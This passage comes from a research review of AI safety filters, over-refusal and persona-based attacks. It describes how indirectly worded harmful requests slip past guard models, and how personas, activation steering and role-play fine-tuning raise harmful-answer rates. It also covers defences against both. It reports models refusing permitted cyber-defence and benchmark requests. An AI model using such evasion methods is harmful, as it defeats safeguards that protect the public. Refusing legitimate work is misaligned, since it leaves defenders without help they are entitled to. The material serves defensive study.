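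Karne then tightened both thresholds until each pair flagged no more than 1% of ordinary chats. Under that limit, the best pair leaked 163 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard by itself. Averaging the two filters' scores reduced this pair's leaks to 133, but no other pair beat the best single filter that way. All seven filters together leaked 184.

Karne's explanation is that the filters miss the same requests. Fifteen of the 21 pairs did miss requests together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but the excess was often small. At the tightened thresholds, the best pair left 163 leaks. Independent failures would have left 149, hardly better than the 153 from one filter. Most of the benefit of a second filter disappeared because both filters had to flag fewer requests to stay within the limit on false alarms.

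### Retraining a filter on matched wordings

If a filter has learned to rely on blunt wording, different training examples might correct that. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered the indirect version of 105 of those 197. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of ordinary chats.

The table compares five versions of the filter. The first false positive column covers harmless requests worded indirectly. The second covers harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The last column shows average recall on 24 other sets of harmful requests.

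| Training examples added | Recall on answered requests | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, alarming words | Recall on other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
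| The same, with extra protection for harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings raised recall from 24% to 98%, but the filter then flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. All the indirectly worded examples in that training set were harmful, so the filter had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed almost all of these false positives, and recall was still 89%.

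The filter still flagged harmless requests that contain alarming words. Training on the original requests alone had caused even more of these false positives, so the different wordings weren't the cause. Karne reduced them by adding harmless requests that contain such words, again in three wordings, and by penalising the filter during training whenever its scores on harmless text moved away from those of the original filter. This roughly halved the false positive rate to 4.8%, still twelve times the original rate. It also reduced recall on persuasively worded requests from other test sets from 36% to 23%.

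A more obvious remedy, training the filter on hard negatives, lowered its recall. Hard negatives are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, and developers often train filters on them. Karne took 1,350 from OR-Bench, a public test of over-refusal, and added them to the training set with harmful requests in their original wording. Recall on the answered requests fell to 4%. When Karne added them to the training set with both harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, recall on the held-out requests stayed at 91%, but recall on the 24 other test sets fell back to 44%, where it had started. Many of the OR-Bench requests approach a sensitive subject indirectly, and all of them are labeled "safe". The filter apparently learned to treat this style of writing as safe even when the request is harmful.

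The same training improved Llama Guard 3, but with larger side effects. Training on harmful and harmless requests in three wordings raised its recall on the answered requests from 5% to about 90%, but also raised its false positive rate on harmless text containing alarming words from 1.6% to 30%. The extra protection for harmless text lowered that rate to 13%.

The figures of 89% and 98% probably overstate what a developer would gain in practice. The test requests came from the same rewriting process as the training requests, so the two sets were very similar. On the other test sets, the version trained on both kinds of request improved by only 11 percentage points, and it still missed nearly two-thirds of the persuasively worded requests. Karne also didn't test the retrained filters against anyone trying to find their new weaknesses.

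### Filters that read the answer

All seven filters ran before the model replied, and the four guard models received only the request. Karne did not test output filters or exchange classifiers. A leak in this experiment is therefore a request that passed the filter and that the model answered, though a later filter might still block the answer.

The leak rates may not apply directly to a commercial chatbot for other reasons too. Both target models are open, and Karne ran Gemma without a system prompt and with its written reasoning turned off. The requests were single messages in English. The rewriting model also refused to rewrite 29 requests, mostly about biology, and Karne dropped them, so the test provides little evidence about a subject on which Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate their strongest filters. The study is a preprint, and its main findings need confirmation on more models.

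A filter that reads the answer should depend less on the wording of the request. The best evidence for this comes from a separate team, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They collected 41,944 replies from seven open models and labelled a reply harmful only if the model had gone along with a malicious request. Every harmful case in their data is thus a request that a model answered, so a filter's recall on those cases corresponds to *r*. They tested the filters on about 7,000 of the replies:

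| Filter and what it read | Recall | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, request only | 84% | 6% |
| WildGuard, request and answer | 74% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3, request only | 73% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3, request and answer | 45% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on such replies, request and answer | 88% | 75% |

Reading the answer greatly reduced wrong flags, but without fine-tuning both filters also caught fewer of the harmful cases. The fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 improved on both counts. Its results work out to a false positive rate of about 1%. This isn't directly comparable to Karne's 1%, because many of the harmless cases here are safe replies to malicious requests rather than ordinary chats. The study also took its requests from public collections without softening their wording, so its results support reading the answer in general but don't show how well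 this works on indirect requests.

A filter that reads the answer also has to act before the user has seen too much of it. When the same researchers gave their fine-tuned filters only the first 30% of each answer, the filters kept about 85% to 95% of their combined score for precision and recall. But the researchers did not run a complete system that stops answers partway, so they could not measure how much harmful text users would see before an answer was stopped.

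A filter doesn't necessarily use the answer it is given. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) describe an output filter from the company Astroware that reads both the request and the answer. They tested it on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. The first version handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because it was mostly judging the request. In nearly 98% of the unsafe answers it had trained on, the harm began with the first word, so the filter could do well in training without reading any further. Indirect wording in a request could mislead a filter with this fault much as it misleads an input filter.

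The company used a remedy similar to Karne's. It trained the filter further on matched safe and unsafe answers to the same requests, then averaged the weights of the old and new versions. Across six public test sets, false positives fell from 1,465 to 912 and overall accuracy improved, but the filter still missed 30% of the harmful answers in one set. In an earlier attempt, the developers had relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. False positives halved but recall dropped by 17 percentage points, a failure similar to that of Karne's hard negatives. These are the company's own results, and it chose the filter's thresholds on the same test sets, although a check on held-out halves gave almost the same average score.

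Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that filters reading answers can also mistake refusal language for a sign that an answer is safe.

Commercial exchange classifiers may do better than these open filters. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found fewer serious vulnerabilities in its exchange classifier than in its separate input and output filters. But the programme counted successful attacks on a whole system that guards a narrow range of subjects, so its results don't measure the classifier's recall on indirectly worded requests that the model would answer. A direct test would run exchange classifiers on Gemma's answers to the 344 requests. Karne left those answers out of the public data but offers them to researchers on request.

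## What wrongly blocked harmless requests show

A developer can catch more of the harmful requests that get past both layers by setting the filter to flag more readily. The filter will then also block more harmless requests, and the number of these mistakes rises quickly because far more people send harmless requests than harmful ones.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has 90% recall. The filter blocks 90 harmful exchanges and misses 10. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also blocks about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. With a rate of 0.05%, it blocks about 500. In general,

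share of blocks that are correct = (recall × *h*) / (recall × *h* + FPR × (1 − *h*))

where *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful and FPR is the false positive rate. The formula gives 0.9% for the first filter and 15% for the second, so even the second is wrong more than five times for every time it is right. For half of its blocks to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless exchange in 11,000.

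Both filters have the same recall, so the second is the better classifier because it blocks fewer harmless exchanges. Making an existing filter stricter stops more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a new threshold raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.05% to 1%. Among 100 harmful exchanges and about a million harmless ones, the filter would stop five more harmful exchanges and block about 9,500 more harmless ones, or 1,900 for each additional harmful exchange stopped.

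An average over all traffic can also hide a much higher rate of wrong blocks for some users. Suppose security and biology professionals account for 5,000 of the million exchanges and for all 500 wrong blocks. One in ten of their requests is wrongly blocked, while the rate for the whole service is still 0.05%.

### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

Security work shows how this happens, because people who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The requests went to three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers.

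Overall, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates varied more by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of eleven attack terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The two groups also differed in what they asked for, so the words alone may not account for the gap. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals well from a numerical representation of the whole request, but only slightly better than chance from attack terms and claims of authorisation together. The models seem to have reacted to a request's general resemblance to attacks.

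The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. After the researchers rewrote requests to remove such claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Chance could explain some of that drop, because a model that refuses a request once sometimes answers it on a second try. The claims were weak evidence of permission, since anyone can type them and the models had no way to check them.

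The study searched each reply for phrases typical of refusals, which cannot distinguish a model's refusal from a filter's block because a filter's notice can contain the same phrases. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper's figure also includes deflections and answers too vague to use. Some of the phrases were warnings about misuse, which may also appear in helpful answers. Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and found refusals in 35%, compared with 50% for the phrase search. The two methods agreed on 80% of the replies, which implies that the search wrongly counted 35 replies as refusals and missed 5. The individual rates are therefore rough, though the difference between malware analysis and log analysis is too large to dismiss.

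### Benchmarks of harmless requests

Benchmarks for over-refusal collect requests that look dangerous but are safe to answer. XSTest, the first of them, has 250 handwritten prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench has 80,000, also in ten categories. Language models produced these by turning harmful requests into harmless ones on similar subjects, then screened the results. A smaller set, OR-Bench-Hard, contains the prompts that strong models refused most often.

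A grader then sorts the replies. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses OR-Bench's three labels (direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal) and counts both kinds of refusal. It uses only 962 hand-filtered OR-Bench prompts, a sensible precaution when models have judged which prompts are harmless.

The most useful recent results separate filter blocks from trained refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent thousands of benchmark prompts, once each, to six commercial models in August 2026. Two models from other developers graded each reply, and Jordan identified filter blocks from the codes the companies' services returned. The table includes FalseReject (a newer set of harmless prompts) and HarmBench (a set of harmful ones). It lists filter blocks only for Claude Opus 5, the only model with a substantial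 rate of them.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model's refusals | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, filter blocks | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
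| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |

XSTest is now too easy to reveal differences between these models. The harder sets show the familiar tradeoff, with Haiku 4.5 refusing more harmful requests than any of the others but also more harmless ones.

Opus 5 has the fewest refusals on OR-Bench-Hard if only the models' own responses are counted. With filter blocks included, its refusal rate is 23.6%, and it ranks fourth of six. Across all of Jordan's test, the filter blocked 794 prompts to Opus 5, of which 517 came from sets labelled harmless. It blocked 8.7% of the harmless prompts and about 22% of the harmful ones. These benchmarks use harmless prompts chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones, so the small gap is less alarming than it would be on ordinary traffic. Many of the harmful prompts also concern subjects that Anthropic leaves to the model's trained refusals.

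Phrase searches also miscount refusals in the newer models' replies. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers, so one common search method counted refusals in 32.8% of its replies, while the graders found them in 20.9%. The same method undercounted refusals for Opus 5, at 7.0% compared with the graders' 11.5%.

A low refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses too little. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in the protein involved: a harmless human one, one from a serious pathogen, or one from the most tightly regulated organisms and toxins. On the same prompts, 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6%. The researchers also scored how well each model told the risk levels apart, in essence by subtracting one rate from another:

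discrimination = refusal rate on high-risk requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 from xAI scored highest, at 0.787, though it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the high-risk requests. But a high score is desirable only if models should refuse the high-risk requests, and legitimate researchers also work on the proteins in those requests.

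Weidener and colleagues gave all 19 models the role of a helpful research assistant in computational biology. Other roles could change the results, because an assigned role can itself lead a model to refuse harmless requests.

### Thresholds, partial answers and verified access

The simplest remedy is a better-tuned filter, which requires no action from the user. Anthropic's later filters refuse far less ordinary traffic than its first ones did. Further training can also help, although Karne's hard negatives show that training on the wrong harmless examples reduces recall. But a filter that scores only the conversation cannot, at any threshold, distinguish two people who send the same words, such as an attacker and a defender who both ask how a piece of malware survives a restart.

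A model can answer the safe part of a request instead of answering or refusing all of it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a working demonstration of a published software flaw. With an ordinary account, the filter may flag the chat. If the model does reply, it declines to write the attack and offers tools to find affected software and detect intrusions. Those tools may be all a system administrator needs, but a tester who has to confirm that a repair stops the attack still needs the demonstration. If a filter blocks the request before the model can reply, the user doesn't get the safe part either.

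Partial answers also complicate the measurements, because a plain refusal rate does not show them. In *RefusalBench*, nine of 18 models tended to hedge but still help with the high-risk requests.

Verified access gives the provider information that the conversation lacks. In OpenAI's example, a vetted defender gets the demonstration. OpenAI's filters block these users' requests less often, but still block requests for credential theft or attacks on other people's systems. For a smaller group that runs authorised attacks, the company offers GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable. The first level of access therefore relaxes the filters, and the second also changes the trained refusals.

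Anthropic has three levels of access, according to Help Net Security. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis. It is open to security teams, open-source maintainers and some individual researchers, and applicants get a reply within a few days. Red Team Access also covers simulated attacks, but it excludes individuals and approval takes a few weeks. Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

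ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well on the cyberattack benchmark described earlier under Red Team Access as it did with no safeguards, so the remaining filters barely hindered these testers on that benchmark. The many blocks under Defense Access show that the filter stops attacks at an access level meant for defence, but they don't show how often it interrupts real defensive work.

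Verification also burdens the people it is meant to help. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in his own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix before the safeguards stopped the work. He objects that verification means waiting days for approval, handing over an identity document and giving up exemptions from data retention, with no guarantee of acceptance. Anthropic says its general models can still review code and find vulnerabilities in source code that the user owns. By that account, this block looks like an error, though one complaint can't show how common such errors are.

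Access programmes also give AI companies a say in who can defend systems effectively, as Axios points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A large security firm can easily provide the paperwork, but a hobbyist who examines devices at home may not qualify.

### How many wrong blocks to accept

Whether a block is worthwhile depends on what it prevents and what it costs. If *p* is the share of blocks that are correct, *H* the harm that a correct block prevents and *C* the cost of a wrong one, blocking does more good than harm when

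*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In the opening example, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% does more good than harm only if the benefit of one correct block outweighs the harm of more than 111 wrong ones. At a rate of 0.05%, it has to outweigh the harm of about six.

For biological weapons, that condition is easy to meet in theory. One prevented attack could save thousands of lives, while a wrong block may delay a scientist by an hour. Given those values, even the stricter threshold, which adds 1,900 wrong blocks for each extra success, could be justified. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to cybersecurity. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work" to limit what malicious users can do, while the company works to reduce false positives for secure coding.

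Critics of blocking dispute both values. *H* is only the harm that the block prevents, which may be far less than the harm of the attack. A blocked attacker who can get the same help from an openly available model loses only a little time. Campbell and techtipsy argue that attackers face no such restrictions, but this is true only for tasks that unrestricted models do about as well as restricted ones. Companies put their strictest cyber filters on their most capable models, which unrestricted models are least likely to match.

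In cybersecurity, *C* can also be much more than an hour's delay, because a wrong block can cause the kind of harm the filter exists to prevent. A student team under attack may lose a system while a member rewords a question, and an unrepaired flaw leaves a real company's customers exposed.

Repeated blocks may also drive users away. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, an OpenAI engineer said that blocks on people reverse-engineering the software in their own devices were largely accidental and that a fix was under way. Matt Brown, a security consultant who had run into similar restrictions, used the open model GLM 5.3 to examine a gas monitor on his own propane tank. Users who run an open model at home are also beyond any company's filters and account reviews.

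Accepting many wrong blocks is therefore easier to justify for biological weapons than for cybersecurity, where far more people need the restricted help for protection. Even for weapons, the justification depends on the filter preventing harm that the model's refusals would not. If the model would have refused most of the correctly blocked requests anyway, *H* is close to zero for those blocks, and the wrong blocks burden users for little added safety.

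## Experiments on models that are given a persona

A filter can prevent harm only on requests that the model would otherwise answer, and a persona can increase their number. To measure the increase, researchers send the same harmful requests to the same model with and without a persona:

persona effect = *a* with the persona − *a* without it

where *a* is again the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. In an early and widely cited result, Shah and colleagues reported in 2023 that persona modulation raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.5%. Researchers have since run larger experiments, mostly on open models, with personas written into a system prompt, added to the model's activations or trained into its weights.

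The size of the effect depends heavily on how the researchers chose the personas. Some studies use ordinary characters and personality types, much as a business might give its chatbot a name and a manner. Others use personas that a program selected because they produced harmful answers. Those results show what a determined attacker might achieve, but they are weak evidence about role-play in general.

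### Personalities written into a system prompt

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 24 personalities built from the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten of the personalities have one trait set high or low, ten combine several traits, and four represent narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and a mixture of these. The system prompt included a description, about 50 words long, of the personality the model should adopt. The baseline was a neutral assistant with every trait at a moderate level.

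Each of four open models received about 380 harmful requests on eight subjects, including medicine, fraud, computer security and violence. The table shows the share of answers graded harmful for some of the 24 personalities, and the average across all of them.

| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 3.3% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
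| Average of 24 personalities | 17.3% | 31.6% | 25.2% | 28.9% |
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7% | 12.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Low neuroticism | 5.9% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Conscientious, agreeable and low in neuroticism | 14.7% | 47.8% | 37.2% | 43.5% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 42.0% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| Psychopathy | 27.6% | 53.3% | 38.3% | 48.3% |

On average, a personality raised the rate by 14 points on Llama and by 21 to 25 points on the other three. This is broadly in line with Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, where adding a persona to the role-play wrappers raised the rate by 12.4 points. The most harmful personality on each model raised the rate by 38 to 44 points, while Llama's rate stayed below 6% with seven of the 24 personalities. The average therefore depends on the choice of personalities as much as on the models, and would have been lower with fewer villains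 in the set.

Some of the differences are easy to explain, since telling a model to be careless or ruthless encourages it to ignore its training. The combination of conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism is harder to explain, because it describes a calm, responsible and kind person. Separately, these traits keep the rate close to the baseline, but together they raise it about fourfold on Gemma and tenfold on the larger Qwen model. The cause could be the traits themselves or the wording of the description, because each personality was tested with only one description. Either way, a business can't judge a persona's risk just by reading its description.

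The order of the personas from least to most harmful was similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. A test on one model is therefore a rough guide to which personas will be more harmful on another, but it predicts the rate of harmful responses poorly, because the same persona can be several times as harmful on a different model.

Li, Yang and colleagues also tried adding five harmless sample conversations in character to each model's persona description. The average rate dropped from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama and from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma. Gemma's new rate was lower than its rate as a neutral assistant without the samples. The rate on the two Qwen models fell only to about 23%. Sample conversations without any persona also slightly reduced Llama's rate, so some of the benefit comes from showing the model harmless exchanges.

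Two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and QwQ, gave harmful answers about as often as the models without reasoning. With ten of the system prompts, they gave harmful answers to an average of 21.5% and 23.3% of requests, respectively. OpenAI's reasoning models may behave differently, because the company trains them to work through safety rules.

### How the grader affects the result

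Llama Guard 3 graded all these answers, and it makes mistakes. If it makes them equally often with and without a persona, the earlier formula for a grader's errors gives

measured effect = (TPR − FPR) × true effect

If a grader recognises 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a true rise of 20 percentage points would appear as 15, so the persona effect would look smaller than it is.

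However, the assumption may not hold. A grader could label a refusal as harmful if the character insults the user while declining to help, and the persona would then increase false alarms as well as harmful answers. In the violence category, 38% of the answers labelled unsafe were refusals, which suggests some false alarms.

Human checks do little to resolve this. Three people labelled 100 of Llama's answers and agreed well with one another, but their agreement doesn't show whether Llama Guard was accurate. In a separate check on 1,500 answers, Llama Guard agreed with the majority of three automated graders 90.5% of the time, but it was one of the three. Grading errors alone are unlikely to explain the large differences between personas, but they could explain a difference of a few points.

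### Characters in a long conversation

A single-message test measures a persona when the model has just received its instructions. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested personas over conversations of more than 100 exchanges. They gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the manager in the television series *The Office*. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, plus Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash. As a baseline, each model held the same conversations without a character.

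Half the conversations were interviews about the character's life and opinions. The rest were ordinary tasks that people had brought to chatbots, such as planning a trip or finding a recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from the start to the full length. At each point they added one request from XSTest, drawn from either its harmless requests or their 200 harmful counterparts. This let them test the same request after different amounts of conversation without generating a new conversation each time.

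At the start, models with a character refused fewer harmful requests than the baseline and more harmless ones. For example, Gemini, playing the teenager Juno MacGuff from the film *Juno*, refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, while the baseline explained that she lives in a fictional cartoon world.

As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful requests, until their refusal rate was close to the baseline. They also refused more of the harmless requests, but only in the interviews. After 102 exchanges as a character, one model declined to explain how to stage a massacre for a television programme, a harmless request that it had answered at the start.

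The models seem to have become safer because they stayed in character less as the conversations went on. Their answers matched the character's knowledge and style less and less, especially in the conversations about tasks, and became more like the baseline's answers. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two sets of answers had fallen by 41%. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description in the system prompt. Larger models stayed in character better and started with a smaller safety gap, but the gap remained significant even for Gemini.

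This drift offers limited protection. Over 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat are shorter than the ones in this test, so many users would talk to the chatbot while its character is still strong. The conversations before each request were also harmless, and the trend might differ for users who keep reminding the model of its role or who work gradually towards a harmful subject.

The results also measure refusals, and a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. The grader counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declined, and counted any other response in character as an answer. When Gemma played Michael Scott, it interpreted a question about shooting a politician as one about exposing him and gave no advice on violence, but this still counted as answering a harmful request. Some of the early safety gap may therefore come from characters that joked or changed the subject.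 The grader applied the rules well, agreeing with a person on 98% of 50 replies.

### Personas added to the activations

A developer with access to the weights can also create a persona without describing it. For this part of their study, Li, Yang and colleagues used 200 pairs of sentences for each Big Five trait, with one sentence in each pair expressing the trait and the other its opposite. The average difference in activations gave a direction for the trait, much like the refusal direction described earlier. They then shifted the activations at eight layers while the model processed each request:

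new activation = old activation + *α* × (sum of the trait directions)

If the persona is low in a trait, that trait has a minus sign in the sum, and *α* sets the strength. The neutral persona has no traits to add, so the ordinary neutral assistant is the natural comparison.

This method raised Llama's average rate of harmful answers from 3.3% to 61.8%, far more than written descriptions did. It had much less effect on the other models. Gemma's average was 10.8%, almost the same as its baseline. The smaller Qwen model's average rose from 2.8% to 9.4%, and the larger one's fell slightly, from 4.3% to 3.5%. A developer who tested only one method could therefore miss a model's main weakness.

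The conscientious and agreeable persona gave the most surprising result. Llama gave harmful answers to 3.7% of requests when the persona was described in words, but to 81.8% when it was added to the activations, the highest rate of any persona. This may be because Llama's direction for conscientiousness is partly opposed to its refusal direction, so making the model more conscientious also makes it less likely to refuse. The opposition is weak, though, with a cosine between −0.13 and −0.22, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions.

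A stronger persona does not seem to explain the reversal. Li, Yang and colleagues asked another model to rate how strongly three of the personas came through in answers to harmless questions. Of the five strengths they tried, the one used in the main experiment most closely matched the written descriptions.

The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that personas reverse rank between the two methods. Across all 24 personas, the rank correlation between the methods was −0.37 on Llama, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), and slightly positive on Gemma. The conscientious and agreeable persona was also the most harmful on one of the two reasoning models, at 60%, but not on the other.

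Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can't change its activations, so these results matter mainly to companies that might use the technique to adjust a chatbot's personality and to people who run open models. They may need to retest a persona that sounds harmless, and tests as harmless in a system prompt, when they install it another way.

### Fine-tuning a model to play a character

Companies that want a more convincing character can train the model on the character's dialogue. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B separately for each of 95 characters. Before training, the model refused 98.5% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. After training, the refusal rate averaged 74.8% across the 95 versions.

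They then trained three models on ten of the characters and tested them on AdvBench and two other sets of harmful requests. The table shows average refusal rates before training, after ordinary training on a character, and after training with a method the researchers designed to protect safety.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary role-play training | Training with safety protection |
|---|---|---|---|
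| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

After persona training, the share of harmful requests that Llama didn't refuse rose from about 5% to 27%, while Gemma's rose from 2% to 9%. Comparing the models before and after training doesn't isolate the effect of the persona, because training on other kinds of harmless examples can also weaken refusals.

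Differences between characters are better evidence that the persona matters, because the procedure was the same for every character. Llama refused 94.0% of harmful requests after being trained to play Queen Catherine and 88.9% as Stephen Hawking. It refused 44.7% as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, and 23.5% as the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger. The average over ten characters is therefore a poor guide to how a product that offers one of them will behave.

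The protective method first looks for risky examples in the character's training data. It compares how likely the original model is to write each sample reply under two system prompts. One describes the character, and the other describes the character and adds instructions to ignore safety. The method flags an example if

probability of the reply with the unsafe instructions > probability with the character's description alone

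The flagged share ranged from about 20% of the examples for Stephen Hawking to about 41% for Gaston. Most of these examples may not be harmful in themselves. Those for Gaston, for instance, tended to be ruder and more exaggerated than the rest.

During training, the model learns the character from all the examples, but it also pays a penalty when its predictions on the flagged ones move away from those of the original model:

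total loss = role-play loss + *λ* × (change in predictions on the flagged examples)

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. This recovered 64% of Llama's lost refusals and 82% of Qwen's, without making the models worse at playing their characters on the researchers' measure.

Most of the gain on Llama came from the penalty itself rather than from choosing the right examples. When Zhao, Hu and colleagues applied the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen examples, the refusal rate still rose from 73.0% to 82.9%. Careful selection added another 4.2 points. A developer could therefore get much of the protection by limiting how far the model moves from its original behaviour on a random part of the data.

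The method works less well against requests disguised with known attacks. Llama refused 78.8% of these before role-play training, 46.1% after ordinary role-play training and 62.5% after training with the protection. Qwen and Gemma refused slightly more of them after ordinary training than before. Zhao, Hu and colleagues attribute such increases to the models becoming worse at reading requests hidden in code or cipher.

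An alternative is to adjust the trained model's choice of words as it writes, without changing the model itself. The best method of this kind restored Llama's average refusal rate to 94.5%, almost its original level, but it also erased more than half of the improvement in role-play from training.

### Training refusals that hold in any role

Both approaches to role-play training protect one character at a time. A developer of a general chatbot doesn't know which characters users will invent, so the model has to refuse harmful requests in all of them. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, state the goal as

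probability of a safe answer to *q* as persona *p* ≈ probability of a safe answer to *q* with no persona

for every harmful request *q* and persona *p*. The character can still affect the tone and style of the reply, but should not affect whether the model gives harmful help.

The training combines three elements. The first teaches the model to prefer safe answers to harmful ones when it has a persona. The second trains it on sample replies, including helpful answers to harmless requests that look dangerous, to limit over-refusal. The third compares the model's predictions with and without the persona and penalises the difference. The predictions without the persona stay fixed as the reference, because models refuse most harmful requests when they have no persona. If both sets of predictions could change, training could also reduce the difference by making the model less safe without a persona.

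The researchers tested the result with personas that a program had selected for getting harmful answers from a different model. None of these personas had appeared in training. The table gives the average over seven sets of harmful requests, as graded by WildGuard.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, harmful answers | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| Sample replies only | 12.2% | 7.5% |
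| Preferences and sample replies | 9.9% | 7.2% |
| The same, with the persona penalty | 5.4% | 5.2% |

Without a persona, the original models gave harmful answers to 6.7% and 4.6% of requests from the same seven sets. The full training therefore brought the rate under these personas close to that of the original models without a persona.

Much of that improvement comes from the ordinary parts of the training. Training on preferences and sample replies alone removed 50 of Qwen's 60 points. The persona penalty removed another 4.5 points on Qwen and two on Llama. On the set of requests that remained hardest for both models after the full training, the penalty lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers from 22.4% to 13.3%, but Qwen's only from 18.3% to 17.6%. The original Qwen model, with no persona, had answered 32.9% of the same requests harmfully.

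The training made both models refuse harmless requests more often. On five sets of such requests, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 5.4% to 9.1% and Llama's from 12.8% to 17.9%. Training Qwen on sample replies alone had raised its rate to 19.7%, so the combined method offers a better tradeoff for Qwen. Qwen's average score on tests of general ability dropped by two points, while Llama's hardly changed. Both models played harmless characters about as well as before.

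These results come from a fixed collection of personas. Experiments on stacked safeguards have shown that testing a system with attacks prepared against a different one can understate what an attacker could achieve by targeting it directly. Searching for new personas that work on the fully trained models would be a harder test.

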